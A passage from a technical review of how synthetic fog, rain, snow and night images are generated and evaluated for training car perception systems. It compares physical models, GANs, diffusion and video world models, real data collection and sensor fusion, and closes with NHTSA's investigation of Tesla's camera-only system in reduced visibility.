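| Tijink and colleagues, rain | Scale from 0 to 100 | Drops on the lens |
| Lenhard and colleagues, rendered weather | Scale from 0 to 1 | Drops on the lens |

Drops on the lens matter because they are common on real car cameras and can distort or hide a whole pedestrian, while a streak of falling rain covers only a thin line of the image. Tijink and colleagues name lens drops as a likely reason why their images resembled the rainy images in *ACDC* less than those in another real dataset.

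Night is a larger omission, because the fog equation uses a single brightness A for the whole picture, which suits fog lit evenly by the sky. After dark the light comes from headlights and street lamps, and the fog glows around each of them. Clear2Fog works from daytime images, and Tijink and colleagues also concentrated on daylight. An engineer who needs images of oncoming headlights in fog at night would have to render the lamps and their light, because darkening a foggy daytime photograph would leave out the glare, which may be what causes the detector to fail.

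People also behave differently in bad weather, and fewer of them are on the street. The 1,140 real foggy images that Mohamed and Huang used contain about three labelled objects each. A clear photograph with added fog still shows clear-day traffic, with headlights off and nobody under an umbrella. The extra traffic may be useful for training, because real recordings of dense fog contain few cyclists and adding fog to a busy summer street can supply hundreds. But it gives a test the wrong mix of easy and hard scenes.

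### Labels for objects that have become invisible

None of these programs move an object, but its label stays valid only if the object is still visible. Mohamed and Huang kept every original box in their foggy images. In their scenes with a visibility of 50 metres, the contrast of a car like the one in the earlier example falls below one brightness level at about 72 metres. Leaving a box on a car beyond that distance teaches the detector to guess from context, for example by reporting cars wherever a road disappears into fog. Rendered images have the same problem, because the engine labels a drone correctly even when heavy fog hides it.

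Deleting too many boxes is also risky, because it teaches the detector that a faint human shape is background, and a faint shape may be the only warning a car gets. It is safer to delete a box only when the object has certainly vanished, and to mark doubtful cases as "ignore" so that the detector is neither rewarded nor penalised for reporting them. Mohamed and Huang did not compare their choice with either alternative, so the size of the effect on their detectors is unknown.

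Physical models make this decision easier than with real fog, since the program computes the transmission t for every pixel. It can multiply t by the object's contrast in the clear photograph and compare the result with the camera's smallest brightness step and its noise. For lidar, it can count the points that remain on the object. The same calculation is useful in testing. If 30 of 100 pedestrians in a foggy test set have vanished and a detector misses 40, at least 10 of those misses were avoidable, and more training data might fix those.

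## Generating bad weather and darkness with learned image and video models

Physical weather programs produce only the effects that somebody has coded. Many rain programs left the road dry, and fog programs built for daylight can't draw the glow around a street lamp. A learned generator is a neural network that makes images, and it learns from recordings what rain or darkness looks like. If those recordings show spray behind tyres and headlights reflected in wet asphalt, the network can reproduce both without an equation for either. *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists splashes, moving windscreen wipers, reflections and settled snow among the effects that its video model produces.

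Engineers give up some control in return. A network that redraws the whole picture might move a car, which a program that only adds fog to a photograph never does. The network also has no setting for visibility in metres. Much of the work on learned generators therefore aims to change the weather while keeping everything else in place.

### Turning day into night without paired photographs

To learn to turn day into night, the image-to-image networks of the late 2010s needed only two separate collections of photographs, one taken by day and one by night. Training would be easy with thousands of matched pairs, each showing the same street with every car in the same position, but such pairs hardly exist because traffic moves on before dark.

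Most of them were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other. The generator G turns a day image into a night image. The discriminator learns to tell G's output from real night photographs, and training adjusts G's weights to make the discriminator fail more often.

This alone does not tie the output to the input, since G could produce the same convincing night street for every day image. CycleGAN, which Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues published in 2017, adds a second generator F that turns night into day, and a loss for failing to get back to the starting image:

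L = |F(G(x)) − x| + |G(F(y)) − y|

Here x is a day image, y is a night image, and the bars stand for the average difference between pixels. If G removes a parked car, F has no information about where the car was, so the loss rises.

The constraint does not guarantee that labels stay correct. If G turned cyclists into bushes and bushes into cyclists, and F swapped them back, the loss would be zero even though every cyclist's label would be wrong. Only the discriminator would penalize this swap, and only if the resulting images looked unlike real night scenes.

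In the 2019 workshop paper *Semantic Domain Adaptation for Deep Classifiers via GAN-based Data Augmentation*, Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues tested whether training on generated night images helps a classifier recognize objects in real ones. They cropped cars, people, traffic lights and traffic signs from BDD100K street scenes and used a GAN that changes a chosen property of an image, here from day to night. The table gives a classifier's F1 scores on real night images.

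| Training images | Car | Person | Traffic light | Traffic sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Day and real night | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Day and generated night | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

Training on generated night images gave better results for people and signs than training on real ones, but the comparison was uneven because there were 7,245 generated night images of people and only 4,378 real ones. The generated images also raised the score for people in daylight from 0.86 to 0.91, so part of the gain has nothing to do with darkness. In a similar test with snow, the generated images did better in all four classes, but they outnumbered the real snowy images of people by four to one. The GAN was trained on real night images, so this method still requires real recordings, though nobody has to label the objects in them for the GAN.

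### Building an image out of noise

Diffusion models have largely taken over from GANs in image generation. They learn to remove noise. In the version that Ning and colleagues use, called flow matching, a program mixes a real image z₀ with random noise ε:

z = t · ε + (1 − t) · z₀

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture and the value of t, and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the image towards the noise. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise, runs the network, and moves a small step opposite to the predicted direction. It repeats this with each result until t reaches 0.

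If a pixel has a value of 0.2 and the noise is 1.0, the halfway mixture is 0.6 and the correct prediction is 0.8, the noise minus the pixel value. Subtracting half of 0.8 from the mixture recovers 0.2. One big step fails for a whole image because many different images could correspond to the same noise, and the network's best prediction is an average over them. With small steps, the rough layout forms first and the details later. The network also receives a caption with each training image, so a prompt such as "night, heavy rain" guides the steps towards pictures like those with similar captions.

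Rothmeier and colleagues generated their training images from text alone. They used ChatGPT to write 300 scene descriptions each for fog, rain and snow, and Midjourney, a commercial text-to-image model, to turn them into about 18,000 images. Images generated this way have no labels, so the team selected 1,538 and drew boxes around the cars by hand.

They then fine-tuned four detectors pretrained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. Each training set contained 512 clear images and 512 others. The table shows the average precision for cars of one detector, Faster R-CNN, on real test images. But the fog column also averages in results on Foggy Cityscapes, where the fog is simulated.

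| Other 512 images | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.430 | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.537 |
| Clear, a quarter with simple fog overlay | 0.430 | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.541 |
| Generated fog | 0.423 | 0.532 | 0.436 | 0.555 |
| Generated rain | 0.419 | 0.497 | 0.434 | 0.556 |
| Generated snow | 0.422 | 0.503 | 0.432 | 0.561 |
| No fine-tuning at all | 0.396 | 0.500 | 0.404 | 0.519 |

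In fog, training on generated fog added 4.0 points, compared with 0.5 for generated rain and 1.1 for generated snow, so the gain seems to come from the fog itself. A simple overlay added about half as much as generated fog, without a generator or new annotation. In snow, generated rain helped nearly as much as generated snow, so most of that gain had little to do with snow. The gains in rain were tiny.

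Fine-tuning on generated fog made two of the other detectors worse. In fog, FCOS's score fell from 0.448 to 0.421 and RetinaNet's from 0.450 to 0.410. Rothmeier and colleagues consider the comparison with the original detectors unfair because COCO is so much larger than their dataset, so they compare with fine-tuning on clear images instead. But an engineer who already had either COCO-trained detector would have got better results in fog without this fine-tuning. Faster R-CNN's scores also fell sharply when the team trained it only on generated images, without clear real ones.

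### Layout controls, so that the labels still fit

Layout control avoids the need to annotate generated images by hand, which would remove much of the advantage of synthetic data. An extra branch of the network, often a ControlNet, receives a map of the scene along with the prompt. The map may show edges, distances or a segmentation that gives the class of each pixel. If the map comes from a labelled photograph, the generated cars should appear in the labelled positions.

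A detailed map keeps objects in place but limits how much the weather can change. For example, a drawing of every outline in a sunny street, down to the bark of the trees, makes it hard to add snow. A depth map allows a stronger change but lets small objects drift. *AutoAWG* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a system from Xiaomi, therefore keeps fine outlines only for vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and signs, uses coarser sketches everywhere except the sky, and applies the depth map to the whole image.

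Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, combined layout control with a simulator and a GAN at Bosch. Their full method makes labelled bad-weather images in four steps:

1. The CARLA simulator runs a traffic scene in clear weather, records every car and pedestrian, and replays the same scene in rain, fog and darkness. This supplies the matched pairs that real traffic cannot.
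2. A diffusion model redraws the scenes from their segmentation maps to make them look more like photographs. It can also draw snow, which CARLA lacks.
3. A program blends each redrawn image with the simulator's version, with weights that depend on the class. Buildings and sky take 90% of their appearance from the diffusion model, pedestrians 30%, and cars only 10%.
4. A GAN learns from these pairs to change clear images into bad-weather ones. The team then applies it to real clear photographs from *ACDC*, whose labels carry over.

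The team tested the data on real bad-weather images from *ACDC*. For networks that label every pixel, they combined GAN images and blended diffusion images with simple image effects, such as darkening and overlaid streaks. The table gives mIoU multiplied by 100. Every training set includes the clear *ACDC* images.

| Added training images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
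| None | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 | 78.6 |
| Simple image effects | 83.3 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 60.6 | 78.2 |
| Simple effects and generated images | 83.4 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 60.5 | 81.7 |
| Real bad weather | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 | 78.8 |

Shapiro and colleagues report a relative improvement of 4.6% at night, but simple effects alone did slightly better. Adding the generated images changed the scores in bad weather by half a point or less, although there was room for improvement in snow, where real bad-weather images raised the score by 5.6 points. The obvious benefit of the generated images was in clear weather, where the score rose by 3.5 points.

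Results for object detection were similar. The best generated data came from a GAN trained directly on CARLA's pairs, without the diffusion model. It raised average precision in bad weather to 33.9, compared with 33.3 for simple effects and 39.1 for real bad-weather images. The two versions with diffusion scored 32.5 and 32.8, below the simple effects.

With training on one condition at a time, detectors trained with generated night images scored higher in real fog (48.4) than those trained with generated fog (46.5). Similarly, when the added images were real, snow helped more in fog than fog did. A gain in this fog test is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned anything about fog.

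### Generating whole drives

Video world models extend the method from single images to driving sequences. They learn from large collections of video how scenes change between frames, then generate new video to fit a prompt, a layout or a driver's actions. Separate images are not enough to train a network that tracks objects over several frames or combines several cameras.

*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's system for generating driving videos. The system uses the labels of a recorded drive to render lane lines, signs and the boxes around vehicles as a simple video, without textures or weather. A language model rewrites the drive's caption for another condition, such as fog or night, and a world model generates a realistic video that follows the simple video and the new caption. A second model adds the views of up to five more cameras. The system makes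 seven new clips from each real one, with the original labels.

The team trained a network to find lane markings in three dimensions on 2,000 real clips and tested it on 2,800 other real clips. For comparison, they tried Albumentations, a library of simple image effects for rain, fog and darkness. The table gives F1 scores for training with equal numbers of real clips and altered or generated clips in each round.

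| Training data | All test clips | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| With simple image effects | 0.546 | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
| With generated video | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

Here the learned generator clearly beat the simple effects, which produced between a third and just over half of its gain. Most of the gain in rain came from the network getting better across the whole test set, but some was specific to bad weather. Rain clips had scored 7.4 points below the test set as a whole, and that gap shrank to 6.0 points.

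Generated video also improved a 3D vehicle detector, but less when real data were plentiful. It raised the detector's average precision in fog from 0.265 to 0.308 with 2,000 real clips, and from 0.418 to 0.442 with 20,000. Collecting ten times as many real clips helped more than three times as much as generating video from the first 2,000. With six cameras, adding as many generated clips as real ones lowered the score in fog from 0.320 to 0.317, while adding half as many raised it to 0.328.

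These comparisons favour the generator because Nvidia had adapted it to driving with about 20,000 hours of real recordings, selected partly for variety in weather and light, while the lane detector had only 2,000 real clips. If a generator adds no information beyond its training data, the gains may come from those extra recordings, and a team without them would probably gain less.

The same system can generate lidar scans. It stores each scan as an image in which every pixel holds a distance, so a video model can process it with few changes. When the prompt mentions rain, more pulses in the generated scan have no return, as happens with real wet surfaces. Adding generated scans to 2,000 real clips raised a lidar detector's mAP from 0.289 to 0.297. The gain came from buses and trucks, while the score for cars fell slightly. Ren and colleagues do not split these results by weather, so they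 do not show whether generated rain helps a lidar detector in rain.

A year later, Hu and colleagues added generated sunny, rainy and night-time versions of nuScenes videos to the training data. A camera-based detector's mAP on the real nuScenes test scenes rose from 35.5 to 37.5. This result, too, is an average over all weather, and nuScenes contains no fog or snow. AutoAWG's fog and snow examples come from still photographs in *ACDC*. The team made each one into a short video by zooming in towards the point where the road vanishes. In these videos, snowflakes grow but never fall, and near and far objects grow at the same rate, which they wouldn't do in footage from a moving car.

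Ning and colleagues instead use real driving videos to train a model that adds and removes bad weather. They first use an auxiliary program to make rough clear versions of real bad-weather videos, then train the model to turn these back into the real originals. Next, they use the model to add bad weather to real clear videos and train it to remove that weather. They use the improved weather removal to make more realistic clear versions of the bad-weather videos, and train again with these as inputs. Like CycleGAN, the method works in both directions and needs no matched recordings.

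### What Waymo has shown of its world model

The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) announced its own generator in February in *The Waymo World Model*. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. According to NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, a description of a conference talk, Genie 3 generates 24 frames per second and keeps scenes consistent for minutes at a time. Waymo says its version produces both camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather or the time of day with a text prompt. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record. The published examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a flooded cul-de-sac and a tornado.

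These demonstrations show what the model can generate. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo gave no benchmark results or independent evaluations. For example, the company has not published a detector's scores in real fog before and after training on generated fog, or a comparison of generated and real lidar scans in snow.

Measurements would be most useful for the generated lidar. Genie 3 learned about weather from ordinary video, which contains no laser returns, and Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar. A model could generate realistic fog in camera images but still misplace the false lidar points that real fog creates close to the car, especially in weather that Waymo's cars have rarely recorded.

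### Missing objects, mild weather and flicker

Generators tend to fail on the objects that matter most for safety. Shapiro and colleagues found that ControlNet erased small objects and distorted parts of larger ones, such as tail lights, while their other diffusion model rendered people on bicycles poorly. Midjourney often deformed small cars in the distance. Small cars were also underrepresented in the generated fog images of Rothmeier and colleagues, where they made up only 9% of cars, compared with 28% in the real test sets.

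If the generator erases a cyclist but the label remains, the harm is the same as when added fog hides a labelled car. If it adds a cyclist without a label, the detector learns to ignore a cyclist. In an experiment by Shapiro and colleagues, a detector trained on CARLA images scored an average precision of 29.9. Adding images from the diffusion model that works from segmentation maps lowered this to 20.6, though adding ControlNet images lowered it only to 29.5. The experiment does not separate the effect of wrong labels from that of other faults, such as unnatural textures.

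Generated weather can also be too mild. A prompt for "rain" tends to produce what most captioned pictures of rain show, and people seldom photograph the moment when spray from a lorry hides the car in front. The example captions rewritten by Ren and colleagues describe "gentle rainfall" and "gentle snowfall" on a quiet street without pedestrians. Prompting for "very strong snow" helps, but words specify severity imprecisely, and Rothmeier and colleagues had trouble getting Midjourney to show streaks or drops at all. They added these afterwards with simple programs, but this brought little further benefit.

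Generated video must also be consistent from frame to frame. A network that changes each frame separately may put a puddle in a different place each time, and a detector that tracks objects may learn from this that things flicker. To keep the video consistent, AutoAWG, for example, joins the images from all cameras into one large image, generates them together, and starts each stretch of video from the last frame of the previous one. Lidar data must also agree with the camera images. If a pedestrian fades into fog at 40 metres in the camera image but has a sharp outline at the same distance in the lidar scan, a network that combines the two will learn to rely on the lidar more than it should.

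### Filters and what they miss

Ren and colleagues use a vision-language model, which takes video and text as input, to check generated clips for vanishing objects, distorted shapes and other visible faults. It rejected 3% of the clips. According to its instructions, the model receives only the generated video, without the labels or the original drive. It may therefore detect a pedestrian who disappears halfway through a clip, but it cannot detect that a pedestrian is missing from the whole clip. For this reason, the 3% is not an estimate of how many clips have wrong labels.

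Comparing each image with its original can reveal such omissions. Duong, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision*, did this for a set of 34,199 images made from 3,109 photographs, each in eleven versions. The versions come from several kinds of generator:

- For rain and snow, a diffusion model that follows editing instructions changes the sky and the light, and a program then draws drops or flakes on top.
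- For fog, the team used the standard fog equation with estimated distances, so a learned model supplies only the distances.
- For night, they used a faster successor of CycleGAN. Rain and snow at night combine this with the editing model.
- For distant views, another diffusion model paints new surroundings around a shrunken photograph.

The filter passes the original and the new image through the DINOv3 network and scores how closely the two embeddings align, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The team kept a photograph only if eight of its versions scored at least 0.85. This left 3,109 photographs, whereas a threshold of 0.70 would have left 9,827.

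A single score for a whole image barely reflects a worker who fills a thousandth of it. The filter is also biased toward mild weather, because dense fog makes any scene look less like its clear original. It does not cover the other three versions (heavy rain, rain at night and snow at night), which are among the most likely to contain errors. In the team's comparison with real photographs, rain at night was the only condition whose generated images were farther from real examples than the daytime originals were, though only slightly. Duong and colleagues publish the scores for all images, so users can filter these versions themselves. They did not train a detector on the dataset, so how well it would fill a coverage gap is still unknown.

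Ning and colleagues check the objects separately. A segmentation network marks the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in the original and generated videos, and the generator receives a higher reward during training the more the two sets of marks overlap. The comparison is unreliable when one video shows clear weather and the other bad weather, because the segmentation network misses objects in rain and snow. The team therefore computes the reward while the generator runs without a text prompt and mostly keeps the original weather. This teaches the generator to preserve objects in general, but the reward doesn't reflect cars that vanish only when the generator adds a snowstorm.

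Running a detector on the generated images tests more directly whether the original labels still fit. Hu and colleagues did this with generated versions of nuScenes test frames, scoring the detections against the original boxes. The detector's mAP was 0.338, compared with 0.355 on the real frames and 0.182 on frames from an earlier generator, so most objects must still be roughly where the labels place them. The score fell further for rainy frames, from 0.344 to 0.293. The generator could have damaged some cars, or its rain could have made them harder to see. An unchanged score would also be ambiguous, because the generated weather might be too weak to affect detection.

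Using a detector to throw out bad examples creates a worse problem. Suppose a generator turns a clear street with 100 labelled pedestrians into a foggy one and erases 5 of them. A detector trained in clear weather then finds 60. Keeping only those 60 removes the 5 wrong labels, but also 35 pedestrians who are present and hard to see, which are the examples the detector needs to be trained on. A person comparing the original and generated images side by side can usually tell whether a pedestrian has been erased or is just hard to see. Nobody can check every image this way, but a random sample is enough to estimate the error rate. If none of 300 randomly chosen pedestrians has vanished or moved, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% have done so in the whole set.

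## The case for real data, broader pretraining and other sensors

Checking generated images for erased pedestrians takes hours that a team could spend on recording real fog. Some researchers would rather do that, and in tests by Shapiro and colleagues, real bad-weather images did improve the networks more than generated ones in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Others would search existing recordings for the condition, start from a network trained on far more images, or equip the car with sensors that fog affects less.

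### Recording the condition itself

For *ACDC*, Christos Sakaridis, Dengxin Dai and Luc Van Gool recorded several days of video from a car in Switzerland. Each drive covered one condition, and they kept only the stretches where it was intense. They then drove the same route in clear daylight and used satellite positions to match each frame with a clear one from nearly the same spot. From the recordings they chose 4,006 images, about 1,000 each of fog, night, rain and snow.

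Labelling the images took the most effort, at an average of 3.3 hours per image. The whole set took about 13,000 hours, or roughly seven years of full-time work for one person. Annotators first marked only what they could identify with certainty in the bad-weather image. They then used the matching clear image and the surrounding video to label areas they had left blank or got wrong. A separate mask records these changes, showing where a person could not identify the content from the bad-weather image alone. Even with real images, then, developers have to decide whether to train on labels for things nobody can see.

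In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues concluded that high performance in a given condition requires labelled images from that condition. A network trained on Cityscapes images taken in clear weather reached an mIoU of only 38.0% on *ACDC*. Researchers had hoped to avoid labelling by adapting such networks to unlabelled bad-weather images. One of these methods raised the score to 45.7%, but several others lowered it.

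Fog is harder to record than darkness, which comes every evening. Bijelic and colleagues labelled every hundredth frame from their 10,000 km of winter driving and got about 1,000 frames of dense fog (visibility below 100 metres). They considered their bad-weather frames too few for training and used them only for testing. They also recorded 35,000 frames in a fog chamber at visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 metres. A chamber produces real fog on demand, but it is too small for a busy junction or a car 100 metres away.

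A company with a large fleet can record much more. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes tens of thousands of miles driven in snow in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. The company also tests its cars on closed courses, where they can lose traction on ice without endangering anyone. It still simulates rare events, such as the early 2025 snowfall in New Orleans, which it calls a once-in-100-years event. The post contains no accuracy figures, so it does not show how much the real miles or the simulation contributed.

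The best reasons to generate synthetic data are still that some conditions are dangerous or rare. Nobody can responsibly ask a cyclist to ride in front of a test car in thick fog, and a team can wait all winter to record a combination of conditions that a program generates in seconds. Recorded datasets also have gaps. *ACDC* has no images of fog or rain at night because each drive covered only one condition.

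### Retrieving real images instead of generating them

A team that cannot wait for fog to collect new data can look for foggy scenes in existing images. An image generator learns what fog looks like only from its training images, so the team could search those for real foggy scenes and train on them directly.

Information theory makes this argument precise. Let W stand for what fog really looks like, D for the generator's training images, and S for the images it generates. If the generator computes S from D and random numbers alone, then

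I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality, which means that no amount of processing can add information about the world that was missing from the source. If D contains no headlights in fog, the generator can only guess the shape of their glow.

*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) compares the two approaches and finds that retrieved real images perform better. It concludes that retrieval is a critical baseline for judging what generated images add. Image generators have improved since 2024, but the inequality applies to newer ones too.

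Many reports of gains from generated data lack this comparison. A stricter test of Nvidia's generated driving videos, for example, would be to find footage of rain and fog in the 20,000 hours of recordings used to train the generator, label it, and train the lane detector on it.

However, the inequality compares generated images with the generator's training data, and a team that needs fog images usually has a much smaller dataset. Generated images can give that team information from recordings it does not own and cannot search. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* acknowledges that synthetic data remain very useful where privacy, ownership or download size puts the original images out of reach.

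The argument also does not apply to physical models. A program that computes fog from Koschmieder's law uses knowledge from physics, and a driving simulator uses knowledge that its programmers built in, so neither depends on photographs of the condition.

Retrieved images also have to be labelled. A photograph from the web has a caption at best, whereas an image generated from a labelled layout can keep that layout's labels. At the annotation rate for *ACDC*, labelling 100 retrieved images pixel by pixel would take 330 hours. In that time, a person could check nearly 20,000 generated images at one minute each. A fair comparison would therefore give both methods the same number of working hours rather than the same number of images.

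Generation may be most useful for combinations that the original collection lacks. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* suggests generating these. A generator trained on separate images of cyclists, fog and night streets may be able to combine them, although the result will be hard to check because there are few real examples to compare it with.

### Starting from a broadly trained network

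Engineers can also use a huge image collection without a generator by starting from a network already trained on it. They then fine-tune the network on clear street scenes and rely on its earlier training to make it work in fog and darkness.

This approach has overtaken the 2021 results on *ACDC*. Shapiro and colleagues list scores on its test images:

| Method | Bad-weather street images used in fine-tuning | mIoU |
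|---|---|---|
| DAFormer and HRDA | Unlabelled | 56–65% |
| MIC | Unlabelled | 70% |
| CoDA | Unlabelled | 72.6% |
| REIN | None | 77.6% |
| VLTSeg | None | 77.9% |
| SoMA | Unlabelled | 78.8% |

VLTSeg fine-tunes a large network already trained to match images with text. REIN keeps the weights of its large network fixed and trains only small added modules, which may preserve what the network learned earlier about unusual conditions. Both scored about twice as high as the 2021 Cityscapes network, without training on the labelled bad-weather images that had seemed necessary.

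Even for the networks marked "None" in the table, broad pretraining almost certainly included images of foggy streets and night scenes, so their scores are not strict zero-shot results. Those uncounted real examples may have filled much of the coverage gap.

Synthetic weather added little to such a network in tests by Shapiro and colleagues, who used a version of REIN to label every pixel. Averaged over fog, rain, snow and night, its mIoU rose by about one point with either their full synthetic set or simple image effects alone, and by 3.9 points with real bad-weather images. Part of the larger gain may come from new streets and objects in the real images, because the full synthetic set included altered versions of the clear *ACDC* images already in the training set.

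On the separate test images, their version of REIN reached 78.6%, one point above the 77.6% in the table. This gain cannot all be attributed to synthetic weather, because their network also trained on clear *ACDC* images, which come from the same camera as the test images, whereas earlier work typically used only Cityscapes.

Broad pretraining has not solved night driving. Even after training on real bad-weather images, the same network scored about 17 points lower at night than in clear daylight. Shapiro and colleagues also point to the computation needed to run a network with 300 million weights, which matters for a computer inside a car.

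### Restoring the image first

Another group of methods leaves the detector alone and tries to remove the weather from its input. For fog, a program can solve Koschmieder's law for the clear image:

J = A + (I − A) / t

The symbols mean the same as before, so t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera and I is the brightness of the foggy pixel. Dividing by t restores the contrast, but it also magnifies every error in I.

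In the earlier example with a visibility of 150 metres, t is 0.05 for a car 150 metres away, so the program multiplies differences in brightness by 20. The contrast between car and road returns to 0.30, but one brightness level of an 8-bit camera grows from 0.004 to 0.08, and the car looks coarse and noisy. At 300 metres the factor is 400. A single brightness level becomes 1.6, more than the whole range from black to white, so the image contains no trace of the car for the program to restore.

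The program must also estimate t and A from the foggy image. Many combinations of scene, distance and fog could produce the same picture, so restoration methods rely on assumptions about what clear scenes usually look like. If the assumptions are wrong, the restored image contains errors that were not in the detector's training data. Denoising harmed strong speech recognisers in a similar way.

Shapiro and colleagues say that removing haze takes extra time and often fails when several kinds of weather occur together. Bijelic and colleagues report that neither restoration nor training on synthetic fog affected their multi-sensor method's lead over the alternatives, but their main results table has no scores for either.

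Restoration is still worth testing for a detector that was trained only on clear images and cannot be retrained. It does not remove the need for synthetic data, though, because a restoration network has to learn from examples of the same scene with and without the weather, and such pairs are far easier to generate with a program than to film.

### Adding sensors that fog affects less

When fog hides a car from the camera, a different sensor may still detect it. Fog hardly scatters radar waves, although radar measures direction only coarsely. A gated camera sends out a laser flash and opens its shutter only after the light reflected by nearby droplets has passed. Thermal cameras record the heat that people and engines give off.

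Bijelic and colleagues had all of these on their test car, along with lidar and an ordinary camera. They trained detectors on clear-weather recordings from four of the sensors, leaving out the thermal camera, and tested them in bad weather. The table gives average precision for cars that are moderately difficult to detect.

| Input | Clear | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 75.8 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
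| Gated camera | 62.0 | 66.8 | 61.3 |
| Lidar | 57.3 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar | 8.5 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| All four, combined just before the output | 78.0 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| All four, weighted by entropy | 85.6 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

Simply adding sensors made detection in dense fog worse. The network that combined the sensor data just before the output scored 9.8 points below the camera alone. It had been trained in clear air, where lidar and camera agree, and it still relied on the lidar data after fog had filled that data with false points. Adding sensors can therefore create a coverage gap that a camera alone does not have.

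The best network decides how much to trust each sensor in each part of the scene. It divides every sensor's image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes the entropy of each patch:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels in the patch with brightness i. If fog makes every pixel the same grey, H is 0. If half the pixels have one value and half another, H is 1. The network turns the H values into weights between 0 and 1 and multiplies each sensor's features by them, so it can reduce the influence of a sensor that shows only uniform grey. A similar network without this weighting scored 77.3 in dense fog, slightly below the camera alone.

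In Bijelic and colleagues' results, adding sensors to the camera helped least in dense fog, where one would expect the largest benefit. For moderately difficult cars, their method beat the camera alone by 3.2 points in dense fog, compared with 9.8 in clear air. For easily visible cars in dense fog, the camera alone was 0.2 points better. The 9.69-point lead they report for those cars in dense fog is over another way of combining the sensors.

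This result may be due more to the test than to the sensors. Traffic was probably lighter in fog, so the test may have contained few cars that the camera missed and another sensor could detect. The table also covers only cars. A test on pedestrians beyond the camera's range would better measure what radar or a thermal camera adds.

The network also needed a form of synthetic data. During training, the program randomly switched off sensors and set their entropy to zero, so that the network learned to work without them. This altered real recordings to show a failure that the clear-weather drives did not contain. Engineers who add sensors will probably need more such examples, because each sensor can fail in its own way and in combination with others.

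### Tesla's camera-only system in fog and glare

In mid-2021 Tesla began to remove radar from its driver assistance and rely on cameras alone. Its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers and brakes while the driver supervises. In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into FSD after four reports of crashes in which reduced visibility may have played a part.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and will also examine six more recent incidents. The upgrade does not mean NHTSA has found a defect, though Jalopnik describes it as often the last step before a recall.

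The alleged defect is in the software that should detect when the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar environments. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

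Tesla has responded partly by changing its software. It began developing an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 the company said that a method it calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare.

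Tesla's public statements make the most ambitious argument for real data. A July letter from NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), quotes Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and a Tesla post saying that the company's fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any situation, however rare. That is about 200 million miles a day, but miles become training examples only when somebody finds and labels the rare moments in them. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, even when FSD was in use.

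The public documents do not show why the system failed. Direct sunlight may have overloaded the cameras, in which case radar could help but more training images could not. The training data may have contained too few examples of glare and dust. The cameras may also have recorded enough to show that visibility was poor, but the warning software failed to recognise it. Synthetic data are well suited to the last problem because the program that adds fog to an image also sets how far one can see in it, so each image can be labelled with the exact distance.

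NHTSA has asked Tesla for evidence that could separate these causes. It asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust are in the training and test data for the warning software, and how far the system can detect objects in each condition. It also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including the one about the radar document, but the counts of training examples were still due on 12 August. Outsiders may not see those counts, because Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the regulator's page, and nearly all were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

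## Whether the gains appear in the real condition

Tesla's public documents do not show whether more examples of fog would have helped its cameras. Researchers can test whether synthetic examples help by training the same detector with and without them and scoring both versions on real images. Three studies from 2026 did this for street traffic, small drones and bean plants.

### Better in synthetic fog, but not in real fog

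Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on 270,000 clear American street images or on one of the two Clear2Fog versions of them, one with visibility fixed at 150 metres and the other with visibility varied from 50 to 300 metres. They trained each detector three times with different random seeds, which determine chance events in training such as the order of the images.

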